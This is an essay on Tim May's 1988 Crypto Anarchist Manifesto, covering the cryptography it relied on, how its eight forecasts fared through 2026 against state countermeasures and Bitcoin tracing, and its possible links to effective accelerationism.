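# Tim May's Crypto Anarchist Manifesto (1988) and AI accelerationism

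## What the manifesto predicted, 1988 to 1994

*The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* is a one-page essay that Timothy C. May, a retired Intel physicist, wrote in 1988. May predicted that encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, would soon let people talk and trade without any government being able to identify, tax or stop them. He called this social order crypto anarchy. The essay became a founding text of the cypherpunks, the programmers and activists who fought government limits on encryption in the 1990s. Its main idea, that a technology can become impossible for the state to control, now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022, holds that AI should advance as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than regulators. Whether the history of encryption supports that view depends partly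 on how much of May's forecast came true.

May was born in 1951 and joined Intel after a physics degree. Popper (2018) recounts in *Timothy C. May, Early Advocate of Internet Privacy, Dies at 66* that he traced a fault in the company's memory chips to radioactive alpha particles. He resigned at 34, after calculating that his stock options would last him through retirement. He had been a libertarian since reading Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in high school. The idea for crypto anarchy came from talks in 1987 with Phil Salin, an economist who was building an online marketplace for information. According to Epstein (2018), in *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66*, Salin wanted to make ordinary expertise easier to buy. May told him that people would sell bomber plans there, not surfboard recommendations. The obstacle was payment, because a Visa number can be traced to its owner.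 The next day May dug out a 1985 article about anonymous money by the cryptographer David Chaum.

Epstein says May typed the 497-word manifesto in an hour and a half in September 1988. May's chronology dates its release to August, which fits better with the fact that he handed out copies at Crypto '88, that summer's academic cryptography conference. He gave out more at the Hackers Conference the same year, and read the text aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. On 22 November 1992, after members asked for electronic copies of the meeting papers, May posted *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1992) to the group's mailing list. He mentioned a few things he would change, but left the text unchanged for history's sake.

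May had started that list with Eric Hughes, a programmer, and other friends. By 1994 it had between 500 and 700 members, with no charter and no leader. Libertarians dominated the discussion, though a few socialists took part, and May warned readers not to take his opinions for the group's. He remained its most prolific writer. After the list faded in the early 2000s, he posted racist and violent remarks elsewhere, including one in 2003 welcoming a nuclear strike on Washington. Admirers have disowned these remarks, including in HackerNoon's *Reckoning with the talented and terrible Timothy May, the original crypto anarchist*. He died in December 2018.

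### The tools

Until the mid-1970s, two people who wanted to write in code first had to share a secret key, and anyone who intercepted it could read every message that followed. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman solved this problem in 1975 with public-key encryption. *Crypto Rebels* (Levy, 1993) explains that each person has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private, and whatever one key locks only the other can open. A stranger can therefore lock a message with your public key, and only you can read it. If a message opens with your public key, you must have locked it with your private key, so it carries your signature. A public key can also serve as a name, since people can use it to recognise the same correspondent again without learning anything else about who that is.

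Encryption hides what people write but not who writes to whom. In *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981), Chaum proposed sending mail through a chain of servers, which the cypherpunks later built and called remailers. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption, one for each server. Each server strips off one layer and finds only the next address. It also shuffles its outgoing mail so that an eavesdropper cannot match what goes in with what comes out. No server knows more than its two neighbours in the chain, and Kapadia (2009) notes in lecture slides of the same title that one honest server is enough to protect the sender.

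Chaum's digital cash depends on a technique called a blind signature. A bank publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power *d* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by doing the same to it with *e*, which recovers the original number.

- The customer picks a random serial number *m* for the coin and a random disguise *r*, and sends the bank *m·rᵉ*.
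- The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and signs what it received. The result is *mᵈ·r*, because *d* cancels *e*.
- The customer divides by *r* and is left with *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a serial number that the bank has never seen.

When the coin comes back, the bank can verify its own signature and check that nobody has spent *m* before, but it cannot tell whose coin it was. Chaum's patent filing, *Blind Signature Systems* (1987), aims to protect this anonymity for the payer. The bank can still identify a seller who deposits the coin. May wanted both sides hidden, so he had a low opinion of the commercial versions.

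May adopted Chaum's mathematics but not his aim of protecting both individuals and organisations. Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete*, proposed a system in which people would keep their privacy and organisations would be better protected against fraud. An organisation could limit each person to one pseudonym and hold that person to account for abusing it.

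The manifesto also relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to show a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince your friend without revealing which ball is which colour. According to Levy, the cypherpunks imagined that techniques for disclosing a single fact could, for example, let a police officer confirm that a driver has a licence without learning the driver's name.

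This system depends on reputation. Anonymous people can't take each other to court, so they have to rely on a dealer's record instead of a contract. A pseudonym with years of signed endorsements from satisfied customers is worth money, and a dealer who loses that reputation by cheating must start again from nothing.

An engineer with a confidential chip design might sell it as follows. A buyer looking for such a design creates a new pair of keys and sends an advertisement, with the public key attached, through a chain of remailers to a public newsgroup. The engineer also creates a new pair and replies with a description, a price and the new public key, all encrypted so that only the buyer can read it. The reply goes through other remailers to the same newsgroup, where thousands of people may download it. After some haggling, the two choose an escrow agent, whom they also know only by a key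 and a long record of honest dealing. The buyer sends the agent digital coins, the engineer sends the buyer the design, and the agent releases the money. The engineer immediately exchanges the coins for new ones to make sure that nobody has already spent them. Neither party learns the other's name or country.

May argued that an escrow agent wouldn't steal the coins because it makes its living from escrow and can never tell a real customer from someone testing its honesty. That works as long as future business is worth more than the current deal. May called fraud one of the most interesting problems in crypto anarchy and advised people not to stake too much on any single transaction. Escrow also suits information far better than physical goods, which someone has to post to an address.

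### The forecasts

The manifesto contains eight forecasts that one can check against later events.

1. People will communicate over networks without anyone being able to trace them.
2. They will do business and sign electronic contracts without learning each other's "True Name", or legal identity.
3. Reputations will matter far more in dealings than the credit ratings of 1988.
4. Governments will find their power to regulate, and to tax and control economic dealings, completely altered. May plainly meant weakened.
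5. National secrets, stolen material and intellectual property will trade openly, in a "liquid market" for whatever fits into words and pictures.
6. Criminals will use the same system, and there will be markets for extortion and assassination.
7. The state will try to slow or stop the technology, citing national security, drug dealers, tax evaders and the fear of social disintegration.
8. Within ten years, faster computers and networks will make all this affordable and "essentially unstoppable".

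Some of these predictions were safer than others. State resistance hardly counts as a prediction, since it had already begun. Levy reports that in 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, warned cryptographers that attending a conference might break arms-control rules. The tax forecast is the hardest to judge because May gave no figure or date. In 1994 he wrote that he had never expected the tax system to collapse overnight, and in *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (1997) he guessed that major effects would take decades. His ten-year deadline of 1998 applies only to the tools becoming cheap and impossible to suppress, not to governments losing control.

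May supported the forecasts with two analogies. He wrote that printing had reduced the power of the medieval guilds, and that cryptography would do the same to corporations and to government interference in trade. His second analogy was barbed wire, a seemingly minor invention that let ranchers fence off the American frontier and so changed what owning land there meant. He predicted that cryptography, which came from an obscure branch of mathematics, would be the wire clippers that cut the fences around intellectual property. In both analogies, a technology shifts power without anybody voting for it. But barbed wire made property easier to defend, and it worked because the law protected the claims of the ranchers who strung it, so it is at least as good an example of a technology that strengthens owners and the state.

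The opening line, "A specter is haunting the modern world", and the closing call to arise and lose nothing but barbed-wire fences imitate the *Communist Manifesto*. May, a reader of Ayn Rand, said he copied the style deliberately and ironically. He also borrowed its sense of inevitability. Marx and Engels presented the fall of the bourgeoisie as inevitable, and May wrote about the state in the same spirit. "Crypto-anarchy is inevitable, and changes everything," May (1993) told the list. He admitted to Levy that his side would lose a public vote, but he did not think it mattered because he expected the change to come through technology, not politics.

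### The dangers May accepted

May conceded in the manifesto that many of the state's concerns about crypto anarchy "will be valid," but wrote that they would not halt its spread. He explained why he accepted this in *The Cyphernomicon* (May 1994), a very long list of questions and answers that he finished that September. He called the harms "very real" but smaller on the whole than the benefits. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had been aghast to hear about the assassination markets in 1988 and told May it was immoral even to keep working out the implications. May disagreed, arguing that developing an idea is not an act of aggression and that people do not ban closed doors because criminals meet behind them.

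May's writing already showed the contempt found in his later postings. He saw a benefit even in the worst case, assassination markets, because they would frighten politicians, and he wrote that some people "simply need killing". When asked what would become of the poor if crypto anarchy succeeded, he answered "So?" and then added that lower taxes would leave more money for charity.

May's main defence was that states had killed a hundred million people or more in the twentieth century, and he found it hard to imagine crypto anarchy doing anything as bad. In a passage on contract killing, the *Cyphernomicon* tells readers to console themselves that fewer people will die in state-sponsored wars and terrorism. That would be true only if crypto anarchy shrinks the state. If governments keep their armies and the murder markets open anyway, the contract killings add to the deaths that states cause.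 May did not estimate either number. He also asked how anyone could know that the result would not be barbarism or nuclear war, and answered that nobody could.

In one answer in the *Cyphernomicon*, May is more cautious about whether people should stop some technologies before anyone deploys them. His answer used to be no, with nuclear and biological weapons as the only clear exceptions. By 1994 he was less sure because of key escrow, a scheme in which a third party holds copies of people's private keys for the police to request. He feared that a government would make it compulsory once software makers had built it in. So May did not hold that every technology should go ahead, and he was coming to doubt tools that would help a government watch everyone.

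In 1993 May also tried out part of the manifesto. An anonymous message he had written began to circulate from BlackNet, a fictitious organisation that offered to buy and sell secrets and dismissed nation-states, patents and export laws as relics. Sellers were to use a fresh key, a chain of remailers and a public newsgroup, much as in the sale described above. A copy of the message that reached an unrelated mailing list in February 1994 included a request for product plans "from children's toys to cruise missiles". May soon admitted writing the message, and later described it in *BlackNet* (1998) as "an exercise in guerilla ontology". Some readers took it seriously. Oak Ridge, an American nuclear research laboratory, told its staff to report any contact, and somebody offered May information about how the CIA was targeting African diplomats in Washington.

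Five years after the manifesto, BlackNet showed that two strangers could already use free software to make contact and exchange information anonymously, but not to pay each other. The message offered payment by bank deposit, cash in the post or an invented currency called CryptoCredits, and May conceded that untraceable digital money was still missing.

### Hughes's narrower case

A reader could want all of these tools without sharing May's politics. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes started from privacy, which he defined as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself and to whom. He argued that both parties to a deal will remember it and that nobody in a free society can forbid them to talk about it, so the only protection is to reveal as little as possible. A shop that takes cash for a magazine does not need the customer's name, and Hughes wanted electronic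 payments to work the same way. He did not expect companies or governments to provide such systems, since they gain by talking about people, and he concluded that the cypherpunks would have to write the software and give it away.

Hughes was as sure as May that cryptography would spread worldwide, and as hostile to laws against it, but he saw a different purpose for it. His essay asks people to deploy cryptographic systems together "for the common good", whereas May described crypto anarchy as individuals opting out. Hughes treats privacy as part of a social contract, something each person has only as far as others cooperate. He does not look forward to the end of taxation or to markets in stolen secrets.

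## What happened to the predictions, 1993 to 2026

On 16 April 1993, five weeks after the date on Hughes's essay, the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could collect the two halves, decrypt the block and listen. To stop callers from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work until it had verified the block's 16-bit checksum.

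Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that the checksum was too short. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a caller could try random blocks until the other chip accepted one, which took about 40 minutes on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper had failed by 1996 mainly because nobody had to buy it. Free encryption software without government keys was already available, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt.

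### Private messages

Export controls lasted a little longer. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could in practice export only 40-bit keys, so Netscape made a version of its browser with weaker encryption for foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by that version in eight days on idle computers. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, and let companies export 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the police to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By January 2000 the government had largely given up the controls, and companies could sell products of any strength in most countries after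 a single review, while anyone could publish source code online after notifying the authorities.

May predicted that the tools would be cheap and unstoppable by 1998, and for encryption he was close. He was less right about the cause, because he had expected to win without politics. The mathematics made the export controls look foolish, but software companies also lobbied against them because they were losing foreign sales, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein challenged them in court.

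May's forecast was right about the privacy of what messages contain, but mostly wrong about the privacy of who sends them to whom. Most people got strong encryption without asking for it. In April 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read messages, for more than a billion users. But May had predicted untraceable communication, and encrypted messages are often easy to trace. According to a 2021 FBI guide, WhatsApp can report every 15 minutes whom a suspect is messaging, but not what the messages contain. Remailers never caught on. Their nearest successor is Tor, which passes web traffic through three volunteer-run relays and has a few million daily users.

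### How states adapted

Police who could not break the encryption hacked the phones instead. EncroChat sold modified handsets to about 60,000 customers, many of them criminals. In 2020, French police got into its servers and installed message-copying software on the phones. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and nearly €900 million seized or frozen.

The FBI went further and ran its own phone network. It recruited a developer who was building an encrypted phone called ANOM and had him offer it to distributors whom criminals already trusted. The app secretly sent a copy of every message to a server the FBI could read. By June 2021 the police had collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices and made more than 800 arrests. This was a problem for May's theory. He expected reputation to protect people who could not check each other's identity, but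 criminals bought the bugged phones because of the distributors' reputations.

Governments also put pressure on companies. Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the ability to hand over customers' data. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys to iCloud accounts on users' own devices, where Apple cannot reach them. Apple withdrew the setting for British users in February 2025. The government refused to admit that the notice existed for almost two years, until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a full hearing will follow in the first half of 2027. A government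 spokesperson defended the power by citing terrorists, child abusers and organised crime. May had correctly predicted that states would resist and that they would use arguments of this kind.

In the European Union, the dispute is about searching private messages for child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages too. Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025) reports that member governments dropped mandatory scanning from their position in November 2025. An interim law, valid until 3 April 2028, lets providers scan voluntarily but exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law.

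That exemption has looked less secure since a negotiating document leaked on 1 December 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German bar association that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The lawyers fear this would permit scanning messages on the phone before they are encrypted. Parliament wants searches aimed only at suspects. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law before end* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, told the Irish government that delay puts children at risk. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but had no agreement at the start of the month.

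### Money

Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in November 1998, just as the ten years in May's forecast were ending. Bitcoin, launched in January 2009, solved a different problem by removing the need for a bank that a government could close. However, it replaced the bank's books with a public ledger of every payment.

A Bitcoin address is much like one of May's pseudonyms, a key with no name attached. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues (2013) showed that this gives its owner little protection. They used two rules to group about 12 million addresses.

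- If one payment draws on several addresses, whoever made it must hold the keys to all of them, so they probably have one owner. This rule reduced the 12 million addresses to about 5.6 million groups.
- Bitcoin software usually returns the change from a payment to a new address belonging to the payer. If a payment goes to several addresses and only one has never appeared before, that one is probably the change. This reduced the groups to about 3.4 million.

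The researchers first estimated that the second rule was wrong 13 per cent of the time. They cut that estimate to less than 1 per cent by leaving out gambling payouts and waiting to see whether anyone used the address again.

To identify who owned each group of addresses, the researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. Each transaction revealed an address that the service controlled. One known address identifies the owner of its whole group, so they could name the owners of more than 1.8 million addresses, about 1,600 times as many as they had labelled by hand. Most of these owners were companies. But people who want to spend large sums usually go through an exchange, and a court can order the exchange to name its customer.

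Silk Road, an online drug market that opened in 2011, was the closest match to the trading system May had described. Buyers reached it through Tor, paid in bitcoin, left the money in escrow and rated the sellers. For *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013), Nicolas Christin collected its listings for about six months in 2012, estimated sales of $1.2 million a month and found that nearly 98 per cent of ratings were positive. Strangers could trade illegally by relying on reputation, as May had predicted. Escrow agents were less honest than he had argued they would be. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, a later market, disappeared with about $12 million of their customers' money, presumably because the deposits had become worth more to them than the business.

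Cryptography failed to protect Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht. Investigators identified him through an old forum post that included his email address. FBI agents arrested him in a San Francisco library in October 2013 and seized his laptop while it was unlocked. They used bitcoin's public ledger to match about $13 million in bitcoin on the laptop to Silk Road's servers. A judge sentenced him to life without parole in 2015. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025, keeping a promise to libertarian voters.

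Mixers are meant to hide what the ledger shows, and prosecutors have charged people who run them. Roman Sterlingov was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison for operating Bitcoin Fog. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and found the tracing evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Two developers of Samourai Wallet, which mixed its users' payments, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In November 2025 one was sentenced to five years and the other to four.

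Tornado Cash is a better test of May's claim that nobody can stop the technology. Its core is a program on the Ethereum network that its developers can no longer change or switch off. Users deposit a fixed sum and later withdraw it to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The US Treasury banned Americans from using it in 2022. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction code that nobody owns, and the Treasury lifted the ban in March 2025. The program kept running throughout, but governments could still prosecute its developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, and an American jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of the same licensing offence as the Samourai developers. The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and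 breaking sanctions, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on those charges.

The state reaches ordinary users through exchanges, which ask for a passport. Since January 2026 exchanges in dozens of countries have had to collect tax details about their customers under a scheme designed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tax offices will begin swapping the data in 2027. Since July 2026 companies have also needed a licence to sell cryptocurrency services in the EU. Meanwhile, governments have adopted cryptocurrency themselves. In March 2025 Trump ordered a national bitcoin reserve made up of coins confiscated from criminals. That July he signed a law that allows digital dollars if their issuers can freeze them on a lawful order.

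In an interview with CoinDesk in October 2018, two months before his death, May complained about exchanges that demanded passports, froze accounts and reported customers to the authorities. He doubted that Bitcoin's inventor had intended this, and he warned that regulation could turn the technology into the basis of a "dossier society", Chaum's 1985 phrase for what digital cash was supposed to prevent.

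May correctly predicted that untraceable money was possible, but he was wrong that most people would use it. Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014, hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. However, several large exchanges have dropped it, and it is hard to use to pay for rent or groceries.

### Taxes

*Revenue Statistics 2025* puts the average tax revenue of OECD members at 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, the highest the OECD has recorded. The average was about 32 per cent in 1988. In the United States, taxes came to roughly a quarter of GDP in both years. If crypto anarchy had deprived governments of revenue, these shares should have fallen.

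These figures show that the collapse May hoped for has not happened so far. Cryptography may still have affected tax evasion, because income that nobody reports may be missing from GDP as well as from tax receipts, and governments can make up for evasion by taxing wages and sales more heavily, since employers and shops collect that money. *Crypto Tax Evasion* (2024), by Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre, found that nearly nine in ten Norwegian cryptocurrency investors did not declare their holdings, even though many used exchanges that report to the tax office. Most of those who did not declare owed very little. May guessed in the 1990s that large effects would take decades, so his forecast could still come true, but after 38 years it has been wrong so far.

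### Secrets, copies and killings

May expected a market in secrets, but the most famous leakers gave theirs away. Chelsea Manning passed about 250,000 diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks in 2010, and Edward Snowden gave documents about American surveillance to journalists in 2013. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried something like BlackNet, offering to auction hacking tools stolen from the NSA and asking for a million bitcoins. It received bitcoin worth a few thousand dollars, perhaps because buyers could not inspect the goods or trust the seller, and it later published the tools for free. Criminals do buy and sell stolen passwords and card numbers in bulk, so the market exists, but mainly for low-priced secrets.

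Copyright followed a similar pattern. File sharing helped reduce American recorded-music revenue from $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than $7 billion in 2014, but few of the people copying songs used encryption or paid each other. Revenue then recovered to $17.7 billion in 2024, not adjusted for inflation, because streaming subscriptions were easier than piracy.

Extortion, one of the two criminal markets in the manifesto, is thriving. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency, collected more than $1 billion in 2023. Police can sometimes use the ledger to trace ransoms. After Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid 75 bitcoins in 2021, the FBI followed the payment and recovered most of the coins within weeks. Assassination markets have barely developed. A website took bitcoin pledges on the deaths of public figures in 2013, but no known killing followed.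 Most sites that advertise hitmen have turned out to be frauds. Customers cannot easily complain if they are cheated, and reviewing a real killing would be risky.

| Forecast | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Untraceable communication | Partly right | Apps hide what people write, but often not to whom |
| Business without legal names | Partly right | Drug markets manage it; most trade still uses names |
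| Reputation matters more than credit ratings | Partly right | It does in drug markets, while banks still use credit scores |
| States lose the power to tax and regulate | Wrong | Tax revenue is at a record share of GDP |
| Open market in secrets and copied works | Partly right | Copying spread, but mostly for free |
| Markets for extortion and assassination | Partly right | Ransomware is a large business; murder markets are not |
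| The state resists | Right | Clipper, export controls, the order to Apple |
| Cheap and unstoppable by 1998 | Partly right | True of encryption, not of digital cash |

### The mathematics in December 2026

May promised that sealed hardware running his protocols would offer "nearly perfect assurance" against tampering, and the whole manifesto depends on similar confidence in the mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that weakens that confidence (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

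The same discoveries prompted an NSA warning three days earlier, which urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. This uses different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption in use before the switch. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and its price plunged that week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

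None of this means that anyone can read the world's messages today. American and British officials see no immediate threat, and Johnson (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is near (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to*). OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

For May's purposes, though, a later break could be nearly as bad as an immediate one. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read when they can. Switching to stronger encryption doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. A pseudonym that has built a valuable reputation over many years has also left many old messages, and one of them may be enough to identify its owner.

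The replacements may not last either. In July, researchers using Anthropic's model Claude badly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the new standards themselves, though outside cryptographers judged it impractical. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that the timing could hardly be better, since the world is already changing its algorithms and AI can test the new ones first (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he allowed that AI might undermine every hard problem cryptographers rely on, or that the world might turn out to be what theorists call Minicrypt, where shared-secret encryption and signatures still work but public-key encryption is impossible. People could then still sign messages under a pseudonym, but May's system also requires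 strangers to write to each other in private, which would no longer be possible.

May also assumed that advances in cryptography would reach individuals before governments could respond. This time two companies made the discovery, told the American government first and consulted it on what to tell everyone else.

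## How crypto anarchist ideas reached effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, can read like May's manifesto with AI in place of encryption: a powerful technology is coming, governments cannot stop it, and people should help it along. But e/acc's founders did not credit May, and they could have reached the same conclusion independently. If his ideas did reach them, it was probably second-hand, through Bitcoin's admirers and a few people who had known the cypherpunks.

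Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, when an account called Beff Jezos announced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in *The New Atlantis*. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran Extropic, an AI hardware company.

### What accelerationists cite

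The movement's founding argument, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022. It builds on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use more of it. The *Notes* treat life as one result of this tendency and evolution as a special case of it. In this account, intelligence achieves the same result faster by spotting useful patterns in the environment. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisms that are useful. The *Notes* conclude that people should speed this process up, and hold that intelligence will have to leave the human body to spread to the stars.

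The physics supports a weaker claim. According to the theorem behind the argument, a process is *e*ˢ times as likely to run forwards as backwards, where *s* is the entropy it produces. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse. This doesn't mean that a future that burns more energy is more likely than one that burns less, because that also depends on how easily each can come about. Nor does it mean that anyone should want the future that burns more. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed the soil.

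The *Notes* also use biology to argue against regulation. Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in its simplest form, says that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and the other half of firms growing at 10 per cent. Average growth starts at 6 per cent and rises by about 0.16 percentage points in the first year as the faster firms gain share. If a regulator made every firm grow at 6 per cent, the average would stay there. The *Notes* infer that governments should leave markets to find uses for each new technology. But in Fisher's theorem a bad variant only loses share. The equation has no term for a variant that destroys its competitors, which is the possibility that worries people about AI.

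May and the *Notes* both predict that central control will fail, but for different reasons. May thought governments would fail because people could hide from them. The *Notes* argue that planners would fail even if they could see everything, because their models of society are too simple and a corrupt official at the top can ruin the whole system. The accelerationist argument therefore does not depend on encryption, unlike May's.

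In their closing remarks, the *Notes* credit two people, one of whom is Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Srinivasan proposed "network states", online communities that would buy land and eventually seek recognition as countries. May had a similar hope in November 1993, when he described the internet as a "Galt's Gulch", the hidden valley where Ayn Rand's capitalists go on strike. But in the same exchange he made fun of Oceania, a plan for a floating libertarian colony. He thought an ordinary person might try evading taxes online but was unlikely to volunteer to row a barge.

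The other possible link is Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s and argued that capitalism was escaping human control and nobody should try to stop it. The *Notes* credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Their term for where the process leads, "technocapital singularity", appears in the opening line of Land's 1994 essay *Meltdown*. Both ideas are older than Bitcoin, so they are poor evidence that May's ideas reached e/acc through Land.

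Land later took up May's subject in *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*, starting from Bitcoin's lack of a trusted third party. The miners who earn new coins for confirming payments also settle which payments happened, so no official can change the record. Land sees this as the latest stage in capitalism's long effort to secure commerce against politics, now in "crypto-anarchist guise". The essay does not name May, though it has its own joke about a spectre haunting the world. Land also says that property now "consists of keys", meaning that an owner no longer needs a court to recognise a claim. That is too strong, since the FBI was able to take Ross Ulbricht's bitcoins along with his laptop.

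Land leaves privacy out of his argument. His essay notes that Bitcoin permits anonymity but does not protect it, but this does not change his conclusions, because he cares whether capital, rather than any particular person, can escape the state. May cared about the person, so a public ledger that lets the police identify its users would have defeated his purpose.

Marc Andreessen brought e/acc to a much larger audience. He had co-founded Netscape, which had to weaken its browser's encryption for foreign users, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 calls any death that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed down, "a form of murder." 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

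Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" that does not include May. It does include Beff Jezos, Land, John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged*, and David Friedman, an economist whose case for a society without government May recommended to the cypherpunks. Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, who ran *Wired* when it put the cypherpunks on its cover in 1993, are also listed. These choices suggest a shared background more than a debt to May's manifesto. Andreessen and Land had also read each other. Land began publishing the book-length *Crypto-Current* online on 31 October 2018, ten years to the day after the Bitcoin paper, and one of its opening quotations was Andreessen on programmers' conversion to Bitcoin.

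Critics of e/acc also tend to trace it to Land. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls Land's accelerationism a nihilist version of Extropianism, a Californian movement that May knew well.

### People in common

The Extropians were libertarians who wanted technology to end ageing, expand intelligence and take people into space. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), describes a group that wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. That description fits e/acc almost word for word. Verdon's company, Extropic, also has a name similar to "extropy", the Extropians' word for the opposite of entropy, though Verdon is a physicist and may simply have liked the term.

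May posted his manifesto to the Extropians' mailing list on 16 November 1993. A member had asked what the group should do about government, and May answered that encryption would make government decline or even collapse. He invited newcomers to join the cypherpunks' mailing list, but warned them that many of its members only wanted privacy and that others wanted to take power away from multinational companies.

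Some of the people who wanted to speed up all technology encountered crypto anarchy directly almost thirty years before e/acc, but their circle, the Extropians, also included future opponents of e/acc. *a double feature on the extropians* lists Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, each suspected of inventing Bitcoin, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity. In *Nanotechnology*, a November 1996 message to a stranger who had praised that technology in *Fortune*, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended the Extropians and the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence. He now campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI. Because the Extropians produced people on both sides, membership in the group does not show where e/acc's particular views came from.

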